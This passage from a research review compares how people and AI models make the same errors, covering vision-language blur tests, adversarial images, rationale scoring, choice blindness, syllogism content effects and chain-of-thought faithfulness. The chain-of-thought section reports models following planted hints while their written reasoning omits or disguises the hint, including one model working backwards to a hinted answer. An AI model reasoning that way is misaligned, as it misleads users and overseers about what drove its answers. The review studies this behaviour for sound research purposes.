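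A spatial dependence error is a difference in evidence, so it can occur even when the description is good. The researchers did not separately analyze scenes that a person and a model had misdescribed in the same way. Their masks would work on such scenes, and each person would still need to describe only one masked version.

### Answers that hardly depend on the relevant region

Some models give the same answer whether or not the relevant part of the picture is visible. Zhang tested six vision-language models on short questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" For each question, a program located the relevant region and blurred it. Zhang then compared the probabilities the model gave to its possible next words before the blur (p) and after it (q), using a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

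sensitivity = sum over words of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, and the blur changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The sensitivity is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. Zhang calls an answer insensitive if the value is below 0.05, so this answer would count as insensitive even though the probability of "yes" fell by ten percentage points.

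Across the six models and three sets of questions, between 40 and 97 percent of answers were insensitive. Different models tended to give insensitive answers to the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. All six are openly available models of modest size from the LLaVA, Idefics and Qwen families. The largest commercial models may behave differently.

Zhang argues that the image-processing part of each model encodes the blur but the language part doesn't use it. On 83 pictures with insensitive answers, a simple classifier that read only the image-processing part told blurred pictures from clear ones with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models' preferred answers changed on only 2 to 11 percent of the same pictures. But a model can encode blur without encoding anything relevant to the question.

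The results also don't show that these models ignore the picture. When Zhang blurred whole pictures for one of the models, only 6 percent of its answers were insensitive. A model may use the bowl and the napkin to work out that there is a spoon, as a person might. Many questions in one of the question sets, POPE, are also about objects that aren't in the picture. The program nearly always blurred something anyway, and a correct "no" should stay "no" after the blurring.

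Insensitive answers were not reliably worse, either. For one model, Qwen3-VL, the error rate on POPE was 10.5 percent among the least sensitive fifth of answers and zero among the most sensitive fifth. On another set, which tests basic visual distinctions, the error rate was 15 percent among the least sensitive fifth and 25 percent among the most sensitive.

The closest thing to shared errors in the study is 11 questions that three models all answered wrongly, with high confidence and very little sensitivity to the blur. In some, the models denied the presence of a clearly visible object. Zhang emphasises that the models converged on the same wrong answer, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The count of 11 may be too low, because one of the three models gave unusable output on two thirds of the POPE questions.

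The study suggests how a person and a model could make the same error for different reasons, although no people took part. A person might say there is no spoon because it is small and half hidden, and making it clearer would correct them. A model whose answer doesn't depend on that part of the image would probably still give the same answer.

### Changes made to fool a network

Researchers can also start with adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a network err, and test whether they alter people's answers too. Perturbations made with ordinary networks rarely change what people see, but they could still have a weaker effect on people's answers.

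Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes that fool networks also influence people. They used pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage, and changed each picture until ten networks all classified it as the other member of its pair. No pixel could change by more than 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so the changes were noticeable but a cat still looked like a cat. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between the two classes.

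As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which keeps its strength and general appearance but breaks its alignment with the animal. Two networks that had played no part in designing the perturbations gave the wrong answer to most of the pictures when the perturbation was upright, but the flipped version changed fewer than 1.5 percent of their answers.

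People were also more accurate with the flipped version. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, as did 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 with vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues then removed the correct answer from the choices. They might show an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the class that the perturbation favoured more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

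When people called a perturbed cat a dog, they made the same error as the networks, and the researchers had deliberately introduced its cause, the perturbation. But people also make mistakes on unaltered pictures shown for 63 milliseconds, so the perturbation explains only the additional mistakes.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between individuals, was 0.66, which is usually considered a medium effect. The 38 participants were divided among the three pairs of classes exactly as in the 2018 study, so the paper is probably a new analysis of the same data and not a replication.

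They also raise the possibility that the upright perturbation covers details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one misses them. Given unlimited time, people still misclassified 13.5 percent of the pictures with the upright perturbation and 8.9 percent of those with the flipped one. Some of the original effect may therefore come from hidden details, which would cause errors even if people weren't drawn to the features the networks used.

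To avoid this problem, Veerabadran and colleagues ran three more experiments, each with almost 400 people. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a certain class. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither of the classes being tested. For example, one version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people chose the more cat-like one. The largest pixel changes in these experiments ranged from 2 to 16 steps.

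In all three experiments, people chose the networks' favoured version more often than chance. The 95 percent intervals for the excess over chance were 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. If people guess whenever the perturbation doesn't affect them, a rate of 55 percent means that the perturbation determines about one choice in ten, since 10 + 90/2 = 55. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it appeared in every class tested.

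These experiments are good evidence that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but weak evidence that those patterns explain people's ordinary mistakes. The two pictures differed only in these patterns, so even a very slight influence could decide which one people chose. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the cat itself would outweigh that influence. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. They also find that networks that rely on shape match people better.

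### Guessing the network's answer

If people can predict a network's mistakes, they may be responding to the same features of an image as the network. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested whether people can make such predictions, mainly using pictures that look like nothing in particular but that networks confidently classify as objects, such as a golden blob classified as a bagel. Participants were told to "think like a machine" and choose the label the network had given. In each of the eight experiments, which had about 200 people or more, most participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

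Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the results and calculated how often people agreed with the network:

| Pictures and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
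| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: choose from 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: choose from 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two middle columns measure different things. With 48 labels, someone who matched the network on 2 of the 48 pictures counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it on 1. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 percent of blindfolded participants would have met this standard. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures. Still, 10 percent agreement is almost five times the chance rate, so something in the pictures led people towards the network's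 labels.

Dujmović and colleagues suggest that people often agreed with the network because of a superficial feature such as colour. One pattern contains a glowing orange curve, and the network classified it as a volcano. People can easily choose "volcano" if the other labels have nothing to do with orange curves. For ten of the patterns, the researchers therefore offered people the network's label alongside three others that shared the obvious feature, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the volcano. Average agreement with the network was 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance (d = 0.30). With random alternatives, it was 49.8 percent (d = 1.54). The network had been more than 99 percent confident in its label when choosing from a thousand labels that included these alternatives.

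Agreement also depended on which pattern represented a class. For the same ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues picked the most and least recognisable of several patterns that had all fooled the network. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most recognisable patterns and below chance on the least recognisable, a difference of d = 3.15. Choosing extremes partly explains the size of the difference, but if people and the network recognised penguins in the same way, a pattern that the network confidently calls a penguin shouldn't look less like one to people than the alternatives do. They also found types of adversarial picture on which people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

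The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone showed that people's guesses are related to the network's answers, and Dujmović and colleagues showed that the relation is weak and easy to remove. The published 2019 version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* is also more cautious than the preprint and concludes only that this challenge to human-machine similarity "may not be as simple as it appears".

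People can correctly guess a network's error without making it themselves, just as a teacher can often predict that a pupil will write 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 without being tempted to add fractions that way. In the version of the experiment that asked "What is this?", people had to classify the picture themselves, but they had to pick one of 48 labels and couldn't answer "nothing". Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. Similarly, people can say that the golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball without mistaking it for a bagel.

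Most of these pictures have no correct answer, so they can't produce shared errors in the sense used here. The altered digits, photographs and 3D objects do have correct answers, but for those the participants were predicting the network's mistake. A successful guess shows that people can see a feature that connects the picture with the network's label. Only experiments like those of Elsayed and colleagues test whether the same feature misleads people when they classify pictures for themselves.

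### Performance and competence

The networks in these experiments also had to pick a label. Perhaps they would have rejected "bagel" if they had been able to, in which case people and networks differed partly because they had different answers available. Firestone developed this idea in *Performance vs. competence in human-machine comparisons* (2020), arguing that a person and a machine with the same underlying competence may perform differently because different constraints affect how each can express it.

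In a famous adversarial example, a network classifies a photograph of a panda correctly, but calls it a gibbon after every pixel is changed by less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A normal screen can't display a change that small. People still see a panda, but the change never reached their eyes, so their answer reveals little about how they recognise pandas.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the model and the human each other's limitations. Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to their networks that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does outside the centre of gaze. They also showed people each picture very briefly to limit feedback between brain areas, which these networks lack. They found that pictures altered to fool the networks also influenced people's answers, an effect that earlier researchers had assumed didn't exist.

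Equal conditions can also create a similarity that wouldn't exist otherwise. People with unlimited time mostly classify the pictures from this study correctly. When the pictures were shown briefly, people often mistook one perturbed spider for a snake, but someone who can look for several seconds may not make that error. Results from brief displays therefore apply more to a driver who glances at a road sign than to a radiologist who studies an X-ray for minutes.

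When a person and a model make the same error, researchers should ask what each would have answered under better conditions. If the person's mistake disappears with more time and the model's remains, the person's came from a limit on performance. The model's may come from a gap in what it has learned, although a different prompt or a sharper picture might still correct it.

### Controversial stimuli

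Changing the input is most informative when competing explanations predict different answers, which they rarely do for ordinary pictures. For example, a person and two networks that recognise digits in quite different ways will all identify nearly every normal 3 correctly.

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) generates pictures on which models disagree. In simplified form, the method takes two networks, A and B, and changes a picture step by step to increase the smaller of two numbers, such as the probability that A gives to "3" and the probability that B gives to "7". If these are 0.95 and 0.40, the next change aims to raise B's probability. When both reach 0.90, each network gives a high probability to one digit and a low probability to the other network's digit, so at most one of them can agree with a person who chooses a single digit.

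Golan and colleagues generated pictures that neural networks classified differently from one another. Some of the networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits, and others to recognise objects in small photographs. People then judged how likely it was that each class was present in each picture. The networks that best predicted these judgements had learned what images of each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. No network fully accounted for people's answers.

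An adversarial picture must have a correct answer for the network's answer to count as an error, but a controversial picture doesn't need one, because the researchers only check which network's answers are closest to people's. The study therefore compared how well models predict human judgement and did not examine shared errors, though its method could be adapted to do so. Suppose a person and two networks all read the same 5 as a 3, and earlier tests have shown that a short stroke misled one network and the thickness of the ink misled the other. The researcher could generate new digits on which the two networks disagree and see which network's answers are closer to the person's.

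## What people and models give as their reasons

To change a cue, a researcher first has to guess which cue mattered. Asking for reasons seems simpler, because people and language models can both point to the words that settled an answer or explain it in a sentence. But a person and a model can give the same explanation for a mistake they made for different reasons. In the invented X-ray case, the radiologist and the model might both write "ragged edge". The model relied on the scanner mark, and it could have written "ragged edge" because the phrase is common in radiologists' reports.

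### Marked words and written sentences

People explain their judgments about a text by either marking words in it or writing sentences. A computer can score the marked words by counting how many a model also picked, but someone has to read and classify the written sentences.

In e-SNLI, a dataset about how two sentences relate, people were told to mark at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it. If the sentences contradicted each other, they had to mark words in both. If neither was true, they could mark words only in the second. A model that marks different words from people may simply not be following these rules.

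*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together e-SNLI and six other collections, including film reviews and reports of medical trials. Some annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the answer, so the researchers paid others to mark all the evidence in some of the test texts. Medical professionals needed about half an hour for each trial report.

People agreed well on what to mark, with kappas from 0.62 to 0.85 in the six collections with a figure. But some of these figures compare each person with a majority vote that includes that person's own marks, which inflates agreement. People also marked support only for the reference answers, so the marks are not direct evidence about shared errors.

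### Scoring a model's reasons

To illustrate ERASER's scores, suppose a film review reads "A wonderful film for anyone who enjoys waiting for buses". It is sarcastic, but a person and a model both classify it as positive. The person marks "A wonderful film", and the model marks "wonderful film" and "anyone who enjoys".

One overlap score counts words. The person and the model have two words in common, out of five that the model marked (precision 0.40) and three that the person marked (recall 0.67). The F1 score combines the two:

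F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

Another score compares whole phrases. Two phrases match if the words they share make up more than half of all the words in the two combined. "Wonderful film" matches "A wonderful film", since they share two words out of three, but the model's other phrase, "anyone who enjoys", matches nothing. One of the model's two phrases matches (precision 0.50) and so does the person's only phrase (recall 1), so F1 is 0.67. For models that give every word a score instead of selecting some, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the words that people marked have the highest scores.

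Overlap measures only plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues added two tests of faithfulness. Both compare the model's probability for its own answer before and after words are missing:

- comprehensiveness = probability with the whole text − probability without the marked words
- sufficiency = probability with the whole text − probability with only the marked words

Suppose the model responds to versions of the review as follows:

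| Text the model receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.90 |
| Review without the model's five words | 0.30 |
| Only the model's five words | 0.85 |
| Review without the person's three words | 0.80 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the model's answer depended heavily on the words it marked. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means the marked words alone are almost enough to produce the answer.

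The last row applies the comprehensiveness test to the person's words. ERASER does not do this, but it is useful for a shared error. Deleting "A wonderful film" lowers the probability by only 0.10, so "anyone who enjoys" by itself was nearly enough for the model. The phrase score of 0.67 had suggested that the person and the model relied on much the same evidence. However, the model may also be responding to the gaps left by the deletion, as with LIME's hidden patches.

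DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of finding out which words a model relied on. These are the results for a film review classifier based on BERT:

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

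All four rows describe the same model making the same predictions. Attention, the weight the model puts on each word, agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven collections, while attention agreed better with people in five of them. The models are old, but a researcher can still make a model look more human by choosing a less faithful method.

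### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, collected people's reasons for their own answers, including the wrong ones. ERASER lacks these. Forty people each read four short passages and answered a question about each. They then either highlighted the words that explained their answer or wrote an explanation. This produced 74 sets of highlights and 82 written explanations. About 88 percent of the answers were right.

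Most of the 82 written explanations explained little. Sixty copied or paraphrased the passage, often pointing to the sentence that contained the answer. Only 6 clarified something or contrasted the answer with a tempting alternative, while 9 defended a wrong answer that came from misunderstanding the passage and 7 were irrelevant or incomplete.

Pafla and colleagues compared people's highlights with two saliency methods applied to BERT's answers to the same questions. Integrated gradients changes a blank input step by step into the real one and adds up each word's effect on the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and works backwards, dividing it among the parts of each layer until it reaches the words. The researchers used a version of this second method adapted to networks like BERT.

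| Method | Person and model both right or both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 21.6% | 15.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.7% | 20.8% |

Each percentage is the average score the method gave to the words people highlighted, where 1 is the maximum, not the share of words in common. A method that spreads moderate scores over many words will get a low result even if its highest-scoring words are the ones people highlighted. There is also no comparable figure for the overlap between two people. The overlap between a person and the model was greater when both were right or both were wrong, but the study pools those two cases, so we can't tell how similar their evidence was on shared errors.

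In the main experiment, 136 new participants judged whether answers were correct. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, with one type of explanation or none. The researchers told them that everything came from an AI, though some answers and explanations came from the first group. ChatGPT wrote some of the explanations, but for answers it had not given. The researchers told it to explain why each answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

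Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (95 percent), but also 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48 percent). They rated explanations of right answers as better and more helpful, and judged those answers faster and with less effort. The type of explanation had much less effect on how many answers they judged correctly:

| Explanation | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| *Questions with highlights* | |
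| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| No explanation | 79.2% |
| Relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| People's highlights | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| *Questions with written explanations* | |
| People's explanations | 76.7% |
| No explanation | 72.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanations | 67.5% |
| Sentences from the passage | 67.5% |

None of the differences within either set of questions was statistically significant, and Pafla and colleagues say their study was too small to detect small effects. Participants found people's highlights more helpful than either machine method's, but only as helpful as highlighting the answer alone.

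### Explanations that make errors persuasive

Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in explaining a model's wrong answers. A good explanation makes the answer understandable but may persuade people to accept it, while a poor one may alert them to the mistake.

One question in the study asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as Khagan, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The passage also says that he was "posthumously declared" the founder of that dynasty, and the saliency map highlighted those two words. Someone who sees them highlighted can understand the answer and may accept it without noticing that being a founder is not a title.

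The evidence for the dilemma is suggestive. Participants who trusted the AI more judged fewer answers correctly (r = −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). Participants were most accurate with integrated gradients, which they rated as the least helpful method. The researchers speculate that its scattered highlights made people check the passage more carefully, and people did take longer with it. But half of the answers were wrong, so anyone who distrusted the AI had an advantage, whatever the explanations were like. A direct test would give different people good and bad explanations of the same wrong answer.

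The researchers also suspect that people judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the words they would have chosen themselves. They call this explanation confirmation bias, and noticed it in themselves while preparing the study. If they are right, shared errors are especially hard to catch, and get harder to catch the more closely the model's reasons match the person's. A person who would also have answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" will find the expected words highlighted and take this as confirmation.

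Pafla and colleagues seem to have taken the wrong answers with highlights from four questions that both BERT and someone in the first group had got wrong. They asked new participants to judge those answers but did not report whether BERT and the person had relied on the same words.

### How well people know their own reasons

Comparing a person's reasons with a model's assumes that people know why they answered as they did. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper on verbal reports is the classic challenge to this assumption. In one of their experiments, which Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and people described nonexistent differences between the pairs.

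Their reports may still have been partly true. If people examined the stockings from left to right, the last pair may have seemed softer to them. "It felt softer" would then accurately report the last step in the decision, but not what caused that impression. Similarly, a radiologist might accurately report seeing a suspicious shadow without realising that the patient's notes made it look suspicious.

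Johansson and colleagues tested people's accounts more directly in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women, then explained their choices. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Researchers call this effect choice blindness.

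*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier comparisons found no significant difference in certainty, detail or emotion between the false explanations and real ones, so a researcher can't tell from the wording that a reason was invented.

Wu found the same effect with text. Fifty people chose the better of two AI-written replies and justified their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly swapped the chosen reply for the other one. Participants detected 9 percent of the swaps. One person had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it for "specific and accurate information".

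There are several objections to taking these results as proof that people don't know their own reasons:

- People may simply forget what they chose. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* tested this explanation and, as its title states, found that poor memory is not enough to produce the effect.
- People may notice a swap without mentioning it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports signs of this in people's pupils and behaviour. In Wu's study, nine people described the trick afterwards although they had not objected to a single swap, and some justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped one.
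- People may be unreliable only when they have little to go on. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* argues for this, and cites other studies in which people had reasonable access to what drove their decisions. People also notice more swaps when the subject matters to them. Wu puts the figure at 33 to 50 percent for moral attitudes.

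In the experiments, people also gave reasons for choices they had never made. The results show that people can invent a convincing reason without realising it, but not that they usually do so when explaining a real choice.

The third objection does little to support using people's accounts to study shared errors. If those accounts are least reliable when people's evidence is weak, they will be least reliable on blurred pictures and ambiguous sentences, where people and models are also most likely to go wrong.

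### Whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether a chain of thought accurately records how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

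Early models often gave explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review, describes experiments that reordered answer options to bias GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The models often chose the favoured option, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the order. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would give that answer, although its written solution went forwards from the problem to the answer.

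*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 cases with a written hint.

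An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and larger models were not consistently better. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other AI judges:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
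| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All written hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results for the professor differ so much because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of cases they presented the answer as if they had reached it some other way.

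By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers that users see. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models may have left out the hint because final answers are usually short summaries.

Hint tests can also make models look less faithful than they are. Some answers would have changed without the hint, and a few of those would have matched it by chance. Young ran each version of a question only once and so can't separate these cases from real effects of the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that the answer is C might lead a model to produce arguments for C that then determine its answer, so written reasoning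 that gave only those arguments would be incomplete but not false.

Models can also justify choices they didn't make. Wu had 15 language models choose between two replies, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one and asked why. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33 percent. But the models could still read their original choice and their reasons for it. When their first answer gave the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although six models still detected the false claim in nearly every trial. People in choice-blindness experiments can't look back at their original choice, so the results are not directly comparable.

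No people took part in the hint experiments, but the design would suit studying errors that people and models share, because the researcher supplies the cause. Suppose a student and a model both see the professor's opinion and switch to the same wrong answer. Both might then justify it with the same argument from chemistry and not mention the professor. Their errors would have the same cause, but their matching reasons wouldn't reveal it.

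### What matching reasons can show

When a person and a model give the same reason for the same error, they may have relied on the same cue, or they may both have given the reason that sounds most natural for that answer. The second possibility is serious because language models learn from human writing, which includes many explanations.

Matching reasons from a person and a model are weaker evidence that they used the same cue if both tend to give the most natural reason. Suppose, for example, that there is a 50 percent chance they used the same cue, and that their stated reasons match 80 percent of the time if they did. If stated reasons are usually accurate, they might match only 10 percent of the time when the cues differ. A match then raises the chance of a shared cue to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. But if both tend to give the most natural reason, their reasons might match 60 percent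 of the time even when the cues differ, and a match raises the chance to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent.

Different reasons are also weak evidence that a person and a model relied on different cues, because they may describe the same cue differently, as two people may. With the second set of numbers, a mismatch in reasons lowers the chance of a shared cue from 50 to 33 percent.

Stated reasons are more useful when treated as predictions. If someone claims to have relied on a word, changing that word should affect the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that tests explanations of language models' behaviour this way. One AI model looks for odd behaviour in another, proposes causes, and edits the prompt to test them, usually comparing 30 responses per version.

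The model Gemma-3-27B misread a short computer function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the numbers were renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names were a major cause of the error.

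Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They don't treat even their own system's explanations as established, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help another AI predict the effects of the edits. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone.

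Researchers can also compare stated reasons with a series of decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had models make choices on behalf of imaginary or fictional people, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. It estimated from these choices how much weight the models gave each feature, then asked the models to report the weights. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.46, and it rose to 0.71 after the model was trained to report such weights. A model's account can therefore be informative about its decisions and still be wrong about many of them.

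Researchers could combine these checks to study an error like Gemma's in people. A programmer who reads "max" and "min" might also assume that the function stays below the maximum, and might later blame the names. The programmer could then read 40 similar functions, half with misleading names and half with neutral ones, instead of rereading the same function. If the names caused the error, the programmer should make most of these mistakes on the functions with misleading names. The model could read the same 40 functions, and the researchers could compare the pattern of errors that the programmer and the model each made with the reasons each gave.

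## Language models that make human reasoning errors

Some language models give the same wrong answers as people to problems that psychologists designed to mislead. In many of these problems, people or models must judge whether an argument is valid. These are classification tasks with two classes, "valid" and "invalid", so people and models can share errors on them as they can when classifying photographs.

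A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this invalid one:

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Cats need water too, and the same argument would prove that cats are flowers.

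Imagine that a person and a model both call the argument valid. The person knows that roses are flowers and never checks whether the premises prove it. The model completes a familiar word pattern. "Roses are flowers" is a common phrase, and writers usually put such phrases after "therefore" in arguments they endorse, so "valid" is the likeliest next word. Other conclusions would separate the two routes:

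| Conclusion of an invalid argument | Judging by belief | Completing a familiar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Roses are flowers | "valid" | "valid" |
| The moon is made of cheese | "invalid" | "valid" |
| Members of the genus Rosa bear blossoms | "valid" | "invalid" |

The same mistake can also come from misreading the first premise as "everything that needs water is a flower." Someone who did this would call the argument valid even if it concluded that cats are flowers. Researchers therefore often include arguments that use nonsense words, where neither belief nor familiar phrases can help.

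### Content effects

Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject matter of a problem changes how well people reason about it. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and others, people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90 percent of the time if the conclusion was believable.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in five models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and later in almost 1,000 people. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In the easiest task, people and models completed a statement such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing between two endings, one that followed logically and one that was true in the real world. The second task used syllogisms.

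The third was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Many people choose the D and the 3 instead. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

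On the easiest task, people and models were both highly accurate, and content had no significant effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one, and their main error was to accept believable conclusions that didn't follow. On the Wason task, most people did no better than chance even with realistic rules, and only the slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they too did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five the difference was only marginally significant.

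Lampinen and colleagues also compared people and models on individual problems. Syllogisms that more people got wrong were also harder for the models, even among problems of the same type (t(345) = 4.98). The easiest task showed the same pattern (t(832) = 3.49). If these figures come from ordinary regressions, they correspond to correlations of about 0.26 and 0.12, so the relationship is real but weak. Each person answered only one problem of each kind, so one person's set of errors could not be compared with a model's.

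Models were also less confident on problems that took people longer, except on the Wason task, where there was no relationship. Confidence here is the gap between the log-probabilities of a model's two best answers. By the same rough calculation, its correlation with people's response times was about −0.13 on the easiest task and −0.11 on syllogisms. Awkward sentences could produce correlations this small by slowing people down and making models less certain, even if people and models reasoned quite differently.

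The Wason task is the most informative about shared errors because participants had to choose exactly two of four cards, and five of the six possible pairs are wrong. People mostly chose the two cards named in the rule, such as the D and the 3. The models chose that pair less often than people did, and they more often chose a card that the rule does not apply to, such as the F. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people and models may have used different processes. This evidence is not firm, because some models' errors looked more human when the researchers scored the answers another way.

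They offer two explanations for the similarities. Models may have copied the errors from human writing, in which case their errors are not independent of people's and reveal little about how models reason. Or people and models may both have learned that believable statements are usually true, and rely on this even when they should consider only the logic. They propose testing these explanations by changing a model's training data.

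These models are now several generations old. In 2025, Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms and measured belief bias as the difference in accuracy between problems where logic and belief agree and problems where they conflict. The average bias was 10.8 percentage points. It was below 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for a weaker one, so the human error has almost disappeared, but only in some models.

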